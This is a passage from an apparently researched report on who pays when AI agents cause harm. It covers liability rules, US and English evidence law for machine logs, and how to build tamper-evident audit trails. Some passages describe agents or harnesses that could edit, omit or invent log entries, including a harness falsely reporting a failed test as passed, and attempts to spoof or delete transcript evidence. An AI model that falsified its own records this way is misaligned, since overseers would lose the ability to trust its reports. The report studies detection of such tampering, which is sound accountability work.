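One compromise is to hold the deployer liable unless it checked, in which case the developer is liable. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to more checking than either simple rule, and more than is worthwhile. The compromise also fails once the AI is accurate enough for the deployer to stop checking, because the developer then escapes liability and stops investing.

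A court can apply the rule only if it can verify that a check took place. Unless the deployer has a lot of reputation to lose, the court must also be able to verify what the check found. Otherwise a deployer could discover a hallucination, go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues warn that the litigation costs may be unreasonably high. For an agent, a log entry showing that someone clicked "approve" would be weak evidence that they checked its work or of what they found.

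Even with perfect records, the rule can encourage useless checks. Suppose the danger is only 10%, so the risky option is worth taking even without advice, and no check would change the decision. At an accuracy of 0.8, a check that catches 10% of hallucinations saves the deployer about 220 euros in expected compensation, because it usually finds nothing, which moves the liability to the developer. A check that catches 80% saves only about 49 euros, because the deployer stays liable for whatever it finds. If each check cost 200 euros, a self-interested deployer would buy only the one that catches 10%.

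Where a court can verify that a check took place, this compromise limits the case for simply making the deployer pay. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the deployer pay can then be the best rule only if checking is efficient, the starting accuracy is in the middle range, the deployer has little reputation at stake and the court cannot see what the check found. That combination may be fairly common, since many firms use agents for routine work that the public never sees.

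When an AI causes harm that nobody can explain, Htin would instead presume the developer negligent unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. The court would then examine the developer's procedures, and the deployer would have a separate duty to design the reviewer's job so that a person can do it. This avoids making the reviewer what Htin calls a "liability sponge", someone blamed for failures they could not realistically have caught. But a developer could follow the standard and still sell an inaccurate product.

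### If buyers could see accuracy

The case for making developers pay depends heavily on the assumption that deployers can't see how accurate an AI is when they buy it. De Chiara and colleagues show that if deployers could see this, making them pay would give everyone the right incentives. Deployers would check when they should and pay more for a more accurate AI, so developers would invest in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that developers usually keep their training data and designs secret.

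That describes a doctor trying a new diagnostic tool well. It fits less well for a firm whose agent makes 10,000 payments a year, because the firm could review a few hundred of them and estimate the error rate itself. Independent tests would help buyers who can't do this, so better public measurement of agents would strengthen the case for making deployers liable.

The model also treats hallucinations as random, equally likely whether or not the risky option is dangerous. This assumption fails for fraud, because someone who forges an invoice designs it to deceive both the agent and the clerk. Errors then become more common where they do the most harm, so the 95.5% in the example would be too optimistic.

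Finally, De Chiara and colleagues leave out contracts that move liability between the two companies, such as Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generated. In the model's terms, a promise like this gives the developer a reason to invest, and customers can see that reason even though they can't see the investment.

### Why deployers may check too little

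A deployer that pays for checking its agents will do the right amount only if it bears all the harm they cause and nobody else benefits from its checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that neither condition usually holds. Much of the harm is spread thinly, appears late or never leads to a claim. And when a firm checks its agents, it helps create tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge that other firms use for free.

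In their model, each deployer increases its checking until

cost of a little more checking = θ × harm that it prevents.

Here θ is the share of the prevented harm that the deployer takes into account. The deployer does the amount of checking that is best for society when θ is 1. Because each extra unit of checking costs more than the last, a deployer with a lower θ checks too little, and one with a θ of zero does not check at all.

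Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that h hours of checking a week cost a firm 5h² euros, because checking takes staff away from increasingly valuable work, and that each hour prevents 200 euros of harm. One more hour then costs about 10h euros. If the firm bears a share θ of the harm, each hour of checking saves it 200θ euros, so it checks for 20θ hours a week.

| Share of prevented harm the firm counts (θ) | Hours of checking | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit to society |
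|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 2,000 euros | 4,000 euros | 2,000 euros |
| 60% | 12 | 720 euros | 2,400 euros | 1,680 euros |
| 30% | 6 | 180 euros | 1,200 euros | 1,020 euros |
| 10% | 2 | 20 euros | 400 euros | 380 euros |

With costs of this form, the lost share of the possible benefit is (1 − θ)², so the loss is small when the gap in liability is small and grows faster as the gap widens.

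The 30% row could describe a firm that pays for half the harm its own agents cause, while 40% of the harm its checks prevent would have occurred at other firms. Making the firm fully liable would raise θ only to 60%, because it would still gain nothing from protecting other firms. Closing the rest of the gap would take another measure, such as public funding for shared checking tools. Catalini and colleagues recommend treating verification infrastructure as a public good, alongside stricter liability and compulsory insurance.

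The paper's conclusion that firms check too little follows almost directly from its assumption that they count only part of the harm (θ below 1). The paper only sketches this part of the model and doesn't show how large the shortfall in checking is. A company that fears losing customers might count most of the harm, while one whose mistakes hurt scattered strangers might count hardly any.

They also expect checking to vary by field. A firm will pay for expert review where failures are expensive for it, as in healthcare and finance, and will spend more in total as it deploys more agents. Review costs more where mistakes take years to appear, because the reviewer is in effect vouching for the outcome. A misdirected payment will come to light within weeks, when the supplier complains, but bad strategic advice from an agent may look good for years.

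Using a second AI to check the first would reduce the cost, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar systems tend to share blind spots. If both misread the same invoice layout, the firm will have a record of a successful check even though the error got through. Catalini and colleagues also worry about a shortage of human checkers, because people learn to spot errors by doing junior work. A firm that automates this work doesn't bear the cost of the resulting shortage of experts ten years later.

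### Enterprise liability or existing tort law

Two legal scholars draw different conclusions from this kind of economics. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), wants manufacturers and deployers to pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI, whether or not anyone was careless. The argument has three conditions:

- The AI business can avoid the harm more cheaply than anyone else who responds to incentives.
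- Consumers do not respond to incentives, partly because they misjudge risks and partly because their health and disability insurers charge them the same whether or not they use risky AI products.
- The remaining risk strikes people separately, so that the business can insure against it and include the cost in its prices.

Logue would put this into a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and an administrative process instead of lawsuits. Nobody would have to prove carelessness, which would remove much of the cost of proof.

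Logue does not extend the proposal to financial and legal AI. Markets sometimes fall for everyone at once, and an adviser liable for such losses would be insuring against something it can't control. Logue relies instead on existing duties of care and loyalty for these services, with strict liability for failures of execution. The misdirected payment looks like a failure of execution and has little to do with market risk.

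Herbosch thinks existing tort law should be refined rather than replaced, because the hard problems with AI already arise elsewhere. For example, courts have long dealt with uncertain causes in medical cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. Some courts compensate patients for the lost chance of recovery, and Herbosch would extend that approach to AI. Harm that deployers suffer themselves can be left partly to the market, since well-informed deployers will choose better products.

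Herbosch favors something close to strict liability for developers, with exceptions for deployers' informed choices and for AI with large public benefits. US product liability law falls short of this because it usually treats a wrong output as a question of reasonable design and doesn't cover purely financial losses. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, which would often make the developer liable without proof of carelessness.

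Herbosch prefers a negligence rule for deployers because it is flexible enough to require more care from those who are better informed. US courts often judge negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A check that costs 200 euros and is worth 388 passes that test, so a negligence rule could in principle lead deployers to check as much as they would if they had to pay for everything. But the court would have to estimate the agent's accuracy and the quality of the check with much less information than the deployer had.

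Both positions would make developers pay for many injuries without proof of fault. They differ most over whether courts should still examine, case by case, what the deployer did. Logue's scheme drops that inquiry for physical injuries, which saves its cost. Herbosch keeps it because deployers differ so much in what they know and control.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection to strict enterprise liability. Much of the compensation would duplicate insurance that people already have, and they would pay for the extra cover through higher prices. They could end up worse off even if AI became safer. Logue also considers the overlap between liability and people's own insurance, but is concerned that this insurance weakens their incentive to avoid danger. Which concern matters more depends on how much safety strict liability would add,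 which neither estimates.

### When the defendant cannot pay

All these rules work through the threat of having to pay, which has little effect on a company without money. In the illustration with an accuracy of 0.8, a deployer with less than about 14,800 euros to lose would stop checking, even though the harm is 20,000 euros and the check is worth its cost.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2003) analyses this problem for ordinary products. If users can pay for the harm they cause, the law should make only them liable. If they can't, they take too little care, choose products with too few safety features and use them too much. When users are alike, the best rule is for the user to pay first and the manufacturer to cover the shortfall. In the published version, Hay and Spier add that this rule can distort product safety when users differ in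 wealth, so not holding the manufacturer liable may sometimes be better.

If the deployer had 10,000 euros, their rule would make the developer pay the other 10,000. The victim would recover everything, and the developer would have some reason to improve the AI. But the deployer would still not check unless the developer made checking a condition of use or an insurer demanded it.

Developers can run out of money too. Suppose a start-up with 1 million euros sells payment software to 10,000 firms, and one faulty update costs each firm 9,000 euros. The start-up could pay about 1% of the 90 million euros in total losses. Such a fault also makes Logue's third condition harder to meet, because the losses occur together rather than separately. Simultaneous losses are more likely because agents rely on the same few models.

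Logue's scheme would work for insolvent companies only if it required companies to insure, as workers' compensation generally does. Herbosch would give victims a claim against both the developer and the deployer, which helps if one of them is solvent. It helps less if each owes only its own share of the loss rather than the full amount. If a court then assigns 60% of a 9,000-euro loss to a bankrupt deployer, the victim recovers only the developer's share of 3,600 euros. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can always pay, and accept that otherwise the best rule would change and regulation before harm occurs might be necessary.

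### People with no contract

The supplier in the invoice case can at least demand its money from the firm. Suppose instead that the firm's agent confuses two companies with similar names and reports the wrong one to a credit agency as insolvent. That company loses a bank loan as a result, though it has never dealt with the firm or the developer.

Contracts can't protect this trader, however the firm and the developer divide liability between themselves. Market pressure will make the agent better at what paying customers notice, but the trader is not a customer. Either company will consider the trader's loss only if it faces the threat of a claim. Herbosch would place nearly all the losses of such outsiders on the developer and the deployer.

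Yet the trader would get little from either proposal as it stands. Because the loss is financial, neither Logue's compensation scheme nor the product liability law that Herbosch describes would cover it. The trader would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and prove that somebody was careless with a system the trader has never seen. Many of the harms that business agents cause are likely to be financial too. For such cases, Herbosch suggests moving the burden of proof to the companies or treating good logging as part of their duty of care, but either way the outcome would still depend on the evidence in the companies' own records.

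## Rules of evidence for machine records

Suppose the unpaid supplier sues the firm in a US federal court, and the firm offers its agent's log to show that the agent stayed within its permissions. The judge decides whether the jury may see the log (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much to believe it (its weight). The rules of evidence largely determine who pays for proof at each stage.

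### How a log gets in

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) sets a low standard for authenticating a record. The party offering the record needs evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what that party says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the record genuine, so a judge who suspects that someone has altered it may still have to admit it. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) discusses how this standard works for emails, texts and spreadsheets.

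The firm could call an employee who knows the log and can identify it. It could also use Rule 901(b)(9), which allows evidence that describes a system and shows that it "produces an accurate result" (U.S. Code, 2011). An engineer might testify that the software writes an entry whenever the agent uses the payment tool, and that the entries matched the bank's records in tests.

Judges seldom write about this second route. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, finds only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss it. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in two of them. Thirteen of the 19 opinions also mentioned the simpler route of a witness with knowledge.

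### Genuine records and true ones

A record can be genuine and still be wrong. The firm's log might contain exactly what the software wrote, including the words "approved by bookkeeper" next to a payment that no bookkeeper saw. Authenticating the log establishes only that it is the software's log. UNC School of Government's *Key Concepts* describes a North Carolina case in which a phone company employee and a detective identified a set of phone records. That was enough to authenticate them, and the court left any doubt about their accuracy to the jury.

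Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction because it calls for an accurate result in a rule about genuineness. The *Texas Law Review* essay finds that courts blur it too. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat a UPS truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale, partly because the government's certificate did nothing to show they were reliable. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) for this reason. Daniel Capra, who drafts for the committee that proposes changes to the federal rules, agrees that the wording is misplaced but worries about how repeal would affect evidence from simple machines such as electric scales.

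A deployer can't be sure which approach its judge will take, so it would be prudent to have someone ready to explain how the logging works and someone who can say which server the file came from.

### A certificate in place of a witness

Since December 2017, a party has often been able to authenticate electronic records without bringing a witness to court. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, such as an app's data or a security system's entry records, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data from a phone, hard drive or similar source. In both cases, a "qualified person" signs a certificate. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 902*, the party must also give the other side written notice before trial and let it inspect the record and the certificate.

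In the invoice case, the firm's IT manager could certify the log and one of its technicians could certify the copy. The rule does not require either signer to be independent of the firm, though a signer can be prosecuted for a false certificate.

The committee's note in the *Federal Rules of Evidence* justifies the change by the expense and inconvenience of live witnesses. Parties often paid to bring a witness whom the other side then didn't challenge. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer's day in court costs 1,500 euros, a certificate costs 100, and opponents seriously contest one log in twenty. If every log has a certificate and the engineer testifies only in the contested cases, the average cost per log falls from 1,500 euros to 175.

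The supplier can still dispute the log, but doing so now costs more. Under the old practice, the firm paid to bring the engineer to court, where the supplier's lawyer could question the engineer at little extra cost. When the firm uses a certificate instead, the supplier has to find a reason for doubt before trial. The committee accepts in its note that this may require a forensic expert, and treats that as a reason to give the supplier enough time, but it does not make the firm pay the expert.

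Suppose the expert costs 3,000 euros, and the supplier will win its 9,000 euros only if the expert finds that someone altered the log. Paying for the expert is worthwhile only if the chance of alteration is more than one in three. A supplier that put the chance at one in five would let the certificate stand. The certificate therefore saves money in the many cases where nobody seriously doubts the log, but it also lets some altered logs go unchallenged in the few cases where somebody has doubts.

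A certificate leaves other objections open, including hearsay. The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements made outside court to prove that what they assert is true. Federal courts generally hold that a fully automatic entry is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. A note that the bookkeeper typed into the system is a person's statement, so the firm would need an exception, usually the one for business records. To use that exception, the firm has to show that it made the note around the time of the event as part of its regular practice. The supplier can then keep the note out by showing that it is untrustworthy, which again requires knowledge of how the firm works.

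### Who held the log

Investigators rely heavily on hash values to document the chain of custody of digital evidence. A hash value is a short string that an algorithm computes from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string.

| Step | Usual practice | The invoice agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | An investigator takes the device or data and notes the time, place and source | The firm's IT manager exports the log from the firm's own server |
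| Hash value | The investigator computes it at once | The manager computes it after the export, so it can't reveal an earlier edit |
| Copy | An examiner works on a copy and confirms that its hash value matches the original's | The supplier's expert can confirm that the copy matches the export |
| Transfer log | Everyone who hands over or receives the evidence signs and dates an entry | The entries begin with the export |
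| Access record | A system records who opened the evidence and when | The firm's administrators may be able to edit both the log and the record of access to it |

Even if every step after the export is perfect, the supplier learns nothing about what happened to the log in the weeks before it. The likely defendant held the log during those weeks and had both the opportunity and a reason to change it. If the firm blames the model, the developer is in the same position with the log of the model's inputs and outputs.

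A record kept by someone else helps more than a flawless export of the firm's own log. The bank's statement would confirm the amount, time and destination of the transfer, and the agent can't edit it. The statement would not show which permissions the agent had that morning. The firm's log could show them, and the firm could make later edits to the log detectable by sending hashes of it to an outsider as the agent works, or by linking each entry to the one before it.

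Gaps in the chain of custody rarely keep a record out of an American court. Judges usually treat a gap as affecting how much weight the record deserves, and exclude the record only if the gap leaves no reasonable basis for finding the record genuine. If nobody can say who had access to the log for three weeks, the supplier's lawyer can tell the jury so, but the jury will probably still see the log.

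This leniency also helps affected parties. When the log shows that the agent broke its spending limit, the supplier, not the firm, will offer it in evidence. The firm will struggle to argue that a file it handed over from its own server is not genuine. A stricter custody rule would let a careless firm benefit from gaps in its own records.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

These rules largely predate AI systems that draw conclusions. An agent's log may record that 9,000 euros went to a certain account, but it may also contain the agent's assessment that the invoice was authentic and the payment was within its authority. If a human accountant offered that assessment, the court would ask whether the accountant used reliable methods, under Rule 702 on expert witnesses, but the rule does not clearly apply if the firm submits only the log.

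Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close that gap. The first version applied the standards for experts to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. After publication in August 2025, the proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, summarises the comments on the proposed rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the rule was already needed because parties were offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few others saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. WLF (2026), a comment letter from the Washington Legal Foundation, noted that the term would literally cover a computer printout. Proskauer's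 *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a similar complaint from the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group. A witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) wanted standards written for machines instead of the draft's, which borrowed the vocabulary used for human experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against the proposal in 2025.

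In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal and took no further action on it. The new draft covers the products of "artificial intelligence", requires notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges would also consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. That would give deployers a new reason to keep good logs, since poor ones could prevent them from using their agent's conclusions as evidence.

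The draft would make whoever offers the AI's conclusions pay for an expert, and that won't always be the company. Suppose the supplier paid 400 euros for an AI analysis of the company's log because it couldn't afford 4,000 for an expert. The supplier would ordinarily still need the expert to put that analysis before a jury. It could instead use the AI to find the important entries and offer only the entries as evidence, since they look much less like expert opinion.

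Adoption may never come, and the *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest possible date. The evidence proposals published for comment in August 2026 concern Rules 104 and 902, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

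### The draft rule on deepfakes

The committee's second draft rule, 901(c), covers evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI. The challenger would first carry a burden of production, which means presenting enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

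Furman reports that the committee saw no need to adopt the rule yet. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, but that count excludes fakes that nobody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which fabricated recordings from an informant led to an indictment. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

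Brinsa also reports that at the committee's meeting on 15 October 2026, a policy lawyer from OpenAI doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. If that is right, courts will depend more on a file's history. Capra has suggested several facts that could justify a challenge, including odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in custody. Brinsa observes that most of them concern the file's history and surroundings rather than what anyone could see or hear in the file itself.

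That would help a supplier who could inspect the metadata of the firm's log, but it would do little for one who received only a printout. The draft also covers only fabrication by generative AI. If an administrator changed an account number in the log with a text editor, the ordinary low standard would still apply, even though the log would be just as false.

### When the log is gone

A firm that keeps no log avoids arguments about it, but Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) penalises some losses of electronic records. The rule applies if a party should have kept a record for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, the party lost it by not taking reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the missing log. The judge must find that the party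 meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, not just that it was grossly careless, before telling the jury to assume that the log was unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the party.

Suppose the firm's system deletes log entries after 30 days. If the supplier threatens to sue on day 20, the firm has to stop the deletion. If it forgets, the court may give the supplier some help but will not assume that the log was bad for the firm. If the supplier complains on day 40 and the firm had no earlier reason to expect a dispute, the firm normally faces no penalty. The rule also does not punish a firm that never recorded the agent's permissions.

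The rule is much weaker than the adverse inference in Hay and Spier's model. Its drafters limited it because they thought fear of harsh penalties was making companies spend too much on keeping everything. But the rule favours a deployer that chooses a short retention period before any dispute arises, unless another law requires it to keep the log for longer.

### The Post Office and the Horizon system

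In English criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because it considered the requirement burdensome and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of bad data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. That left an older common law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

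In principle, the presumption is modest. If a defendant produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the machine worked. But this only helps defendants who can find such evidence.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it, and often prosecuted. By 2015, more than 900 people had been convicted in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them.

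Subpostmasters could see that their figures were wrong but not why. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records and the detailed transaction data. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, fought a civil claim over a shortfall of about 26,000 pounds without a lawyer at the trial. The court held that because he had signed off the accounts as the Post Office's agent, he was bound by them unless he could prove them wrong. He lost in 2007, and the bill for the Post Office's legal costs, about 321,000 pounds, bankrupted him.

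The Horizon system was properly examined only after 555 claimants sued together. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The claimants had to disprove records they didn't hold, and legal and funding costs took about 46 million pounds of their 57.75 million pound settlement.

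The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. It held that the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no loss had occurred. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own Act.

The presumption was only one cause of the wrongful convictions. The Post Office failed to disclose problems that it knew about, and some defendants pleaded guilty to avoid a more serious charge. If the Post Office had disclosed those problems, many defendants could have produced the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. A presumption of reliability is most dangerous when the party that benefits from it also controls the evidence against it, as a firm does when it relies on its own agent's log.

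The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reform in January 2025, but the presumption was still in force at the start of 2026. One difficulty is that text messages and breath-test readings also come from software, so a duty to prove every such system reliable could bring back the expense that led to the repeal. The duty would suit the invoice agent's log better than a text message, because the software behind the log is complex and one party controls it.

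### Presumptions that a provider has to earn

The European Union also presumes that some electronic records are sound, but only after an outsider has inspected the provider. Under the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, a court must presume that a "qualified" timestamp shows the correct date and time, and that the data attached to it have not changed since. Under a 2024 amendment, courts also presume that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order.

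Only providers that a national authority has approved, known as qualified providers, can offer these services. They have to pay for an independent audit at least every two years. If a qualified provider breaches its duties and someone suffers a loss, the law presumes the provider was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. Someone suing an unqualified provider has to prove fault.

If the firm had its log stamped every night, the supplier's expert would no longer need to investigate whether someone edited an entry the following week. The firm would instead pay for the stamping service as a routine cost of keeping records, and the fees would presumably cover the provider's audit costs. This seems fairer than adding the cost of verification to the supplier's legal bill.

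The presumption is much narrower than the English one. It does not cover whether an entry was true when the firm submitted it or whether the firm submitted every entry. If the agent's software recorded an approval that never happened, a qualified timestamp would preserve the false entry. A firm could also edit the log before having it stamped, so a longer gap between an action and its stamp leaves more time for tampering.

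### What long use can establish

Rule 901 dates from 1975, and lawyers with a strong incentive to find its weaknesses have used it since. This is good evidence that courts can apply it and that a certificate or hash comparison is practical in an ordinary case.

That the American rules seem to work is poor evidence that they put the cost of verification on the right party. The English presumption that computers work properly also seemed workable for years, because the people it harmed could not show that it was harming them. American certificates might be much safer, since someone has to sign them and the other side gets notice. But to know how often a bad record gets through, we would have to count the opponents who had doubts and couldn't afford an expert.

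The federal approach also assumes that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Decades of experience with letters and photographs provide little evidence about whether people can identify a fabricated log, which looks exactly like a real one.

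## What a tamper-evident audit trail requires

The simplest record of the 9,000-euro payment is a text file on the firm's server. The agent's software adds a line to it after each action. This costs almost nothing and is often enough for the firm to find its own mistakes. But anyone who can write to the file can also change it, and that may include the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that investigators of the attack on Hugging Face documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

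Engineers add protections to this file so that it reveals such changes, which makes it a tamper-evident log. Each protection addresses a different attacker or cost.

### From a text file to an outside checkpoint

Suppose the file contains three entries: the firm switches off the confirmation step for new accounts, the agent reads the invoice, and the agent sends the money. When the supplier complains, an administrator changes "off" to "on" in the first entry so that the developer gets the blame.

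A hash chain exposes this edit. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so after the change the first entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the second. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a working version in which a short program recomputes the hashes in order and reports the first mismatch. A developer can build this into its software once, at little cost. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test in which a chained log of 10,000 entries was edited at ten positions. The chain revealed nine of the edits and missed the one in the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

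The administrator can defeat the chain by recomputing every hash after the edit. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 48 microseconds per entry for writing a chained log. At that rate, rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute.

With digital signatures, the software signs each entry or batch with the firm's secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who rebuilds the chain can't sign the new version without the secret key, and the firm can't easily disown a log that carries its signature. The deployer has to pay to keep the key away from the agent and from most of its own administrators.

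If an intruder steals the key, though, they can forge old entries as well as new ones. To prevent this, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a method in 1999 that changes the secret key after every entry. The software computes the next key with a function that nobody can run backwards, then deletes the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Friday can't work out the keys used on Monday, so they can't forge Monday's entries. Entries written after the break-in are still unreliable. A trusted outside machine keeps the first key to check the log later, and the deployer would normally pay for that service.

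Checking an entry takes less work and reveals less in a Merkle tree than in a hash chain. To compare one entry in a hash chain with a trusted later value, the supplier's expert needs every entry in between, and may see payments to other suppliers. In a Merkle tree, the software pairs the entries' hash values, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. To prove that the payment entry is in the log, the firm supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash value from each level of the tree. The expert uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the original.

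Each level of the tree halves the number of values, so a log of a million entries has about 20 levels. The inclusion proof needs one 32-byte hash per level, or about 640 bytes in total. The whole log would take about 512 megabytes at the 512 bytes per entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system. The developer writes the tree software and the deployer runs it, but the smaller proof mostly benefits whoever checks the log.

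None of these protections stops a firm that holds all the keys. It can change the settings entry, recompute every later hash, sign everything again and build a new tree with a new root. If it secretly kept the first key, it can regenerate all the later ones. The new log will pass every test, because the tests only check whether the log is consistent with itself. *Right to History* states that it does not protect against this attacker, since someone with full control of the computer can stop its recording software and rebuild the tree.

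The remedy is a checkpoint, which means the firm regularly sends the latest root to an outside party that stores it with the time of arrival. If the firm later rewrites the log, the new root won't match the stored one. The outside party receives only 32 bytes each time and learns nothing about the payments. A checkpoint also exposes a firm that shows one version of its log to the supplier and another to the developer. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forked logs and could detect all ten with an outside root, but none without one.

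A checkpoint protects only the entries that precede it. Suppose the firm's agent writes 200,000 entries a year, 20 for each of its 10,000 payments. A checkpoint after every 100 entries would come about every four and a half hours. A bookkeeper who noticed the wrong account within minutes would have time to change the settings entry before the next checkpoint. The firm could remove most of that opportunity by sending a checkpoint whenever someone changes the agent's settings, before the agent acts again.

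### Events that nobody recorded

Suppose the agent also sent 3,000 euros to a stranger, and its software didn't log the payment. The log, the signatures and the checkpoint would be the same as if the payment had never happened, so a verifier who has only these records can't detect it, however good the cryptography is. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the software never gave the unlogged payment a number.

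A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains every relevant event. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hearsay* that a log can pass an integrity check without being complete. The harness, the software that runs an agent, usually writes the agent's log. They made one harness leave the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28.

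Logs can also have gaps when no one is being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply from its model that contains several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 logs were incomplete for this or a similar reason. Dai and colleagues also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

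Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Three AI examiners correctly named the fault that the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of one set of runs. But when Dai and colleagues altered the logs, the best of the three noticed only about half of the alterations. Another examiner flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. A supplier who pays for a cheap AI analysis may therefore learn what went wrong if the firm's log is unaltered, but can't rely on the analysis to show that it is.

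Dai and colleagues had much more success with an independent record of the same actions, made by a system that the agent doesn't control. Theirs captured the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They compared it with the harness's log, looking for actions missing from the log and logged actions that never happened. Using rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

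The company that hosts the model can supply part of such a record. In the same experiment, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the independent record exactly. But those copies show only what passed between the harness and the model. When Dai and colleagues made a harness report to its model that a failed test had passed, the traffic record contained the same false report, but the separate record of programs revealed that it was false. A bank statement has a similar role for a payment agent, because it shows what happened to the money regardless of what the software reported to the model.

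### Three conditions for checking a claim

Companies often make broad promises about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can check such a promise until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The paper adds three conditions that matter especially for agents.

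- An independent record has to cover the actions, so that an action missing from the agent's log still shows up somewhere.
- The authorisation has to cover the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient and the attachment.
- The auditor has to test completeness separately from integrity, because a log can pass every integrity test with entries missing.

Zhao and colleagues use the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. They limit the firm's promise to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The firm promises that, before each one was sent, a signed-in person approved a permission naming the recipient and the file's hash value. The evidence consists of the agent's log, the permissions log of a separate authorisation server, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email passes through.

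The agent's configuration shows that it can email anyone and that someone set up an approval step. The auditor can't decide the claim from this, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent. One email does comply. A person approved it at 10:02:11, the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15, and the recipient and file match in all three records. That is good evidence for this email, but the auditor could call the March claim supported only after matching every email in a complete gateway log to a valid permission.

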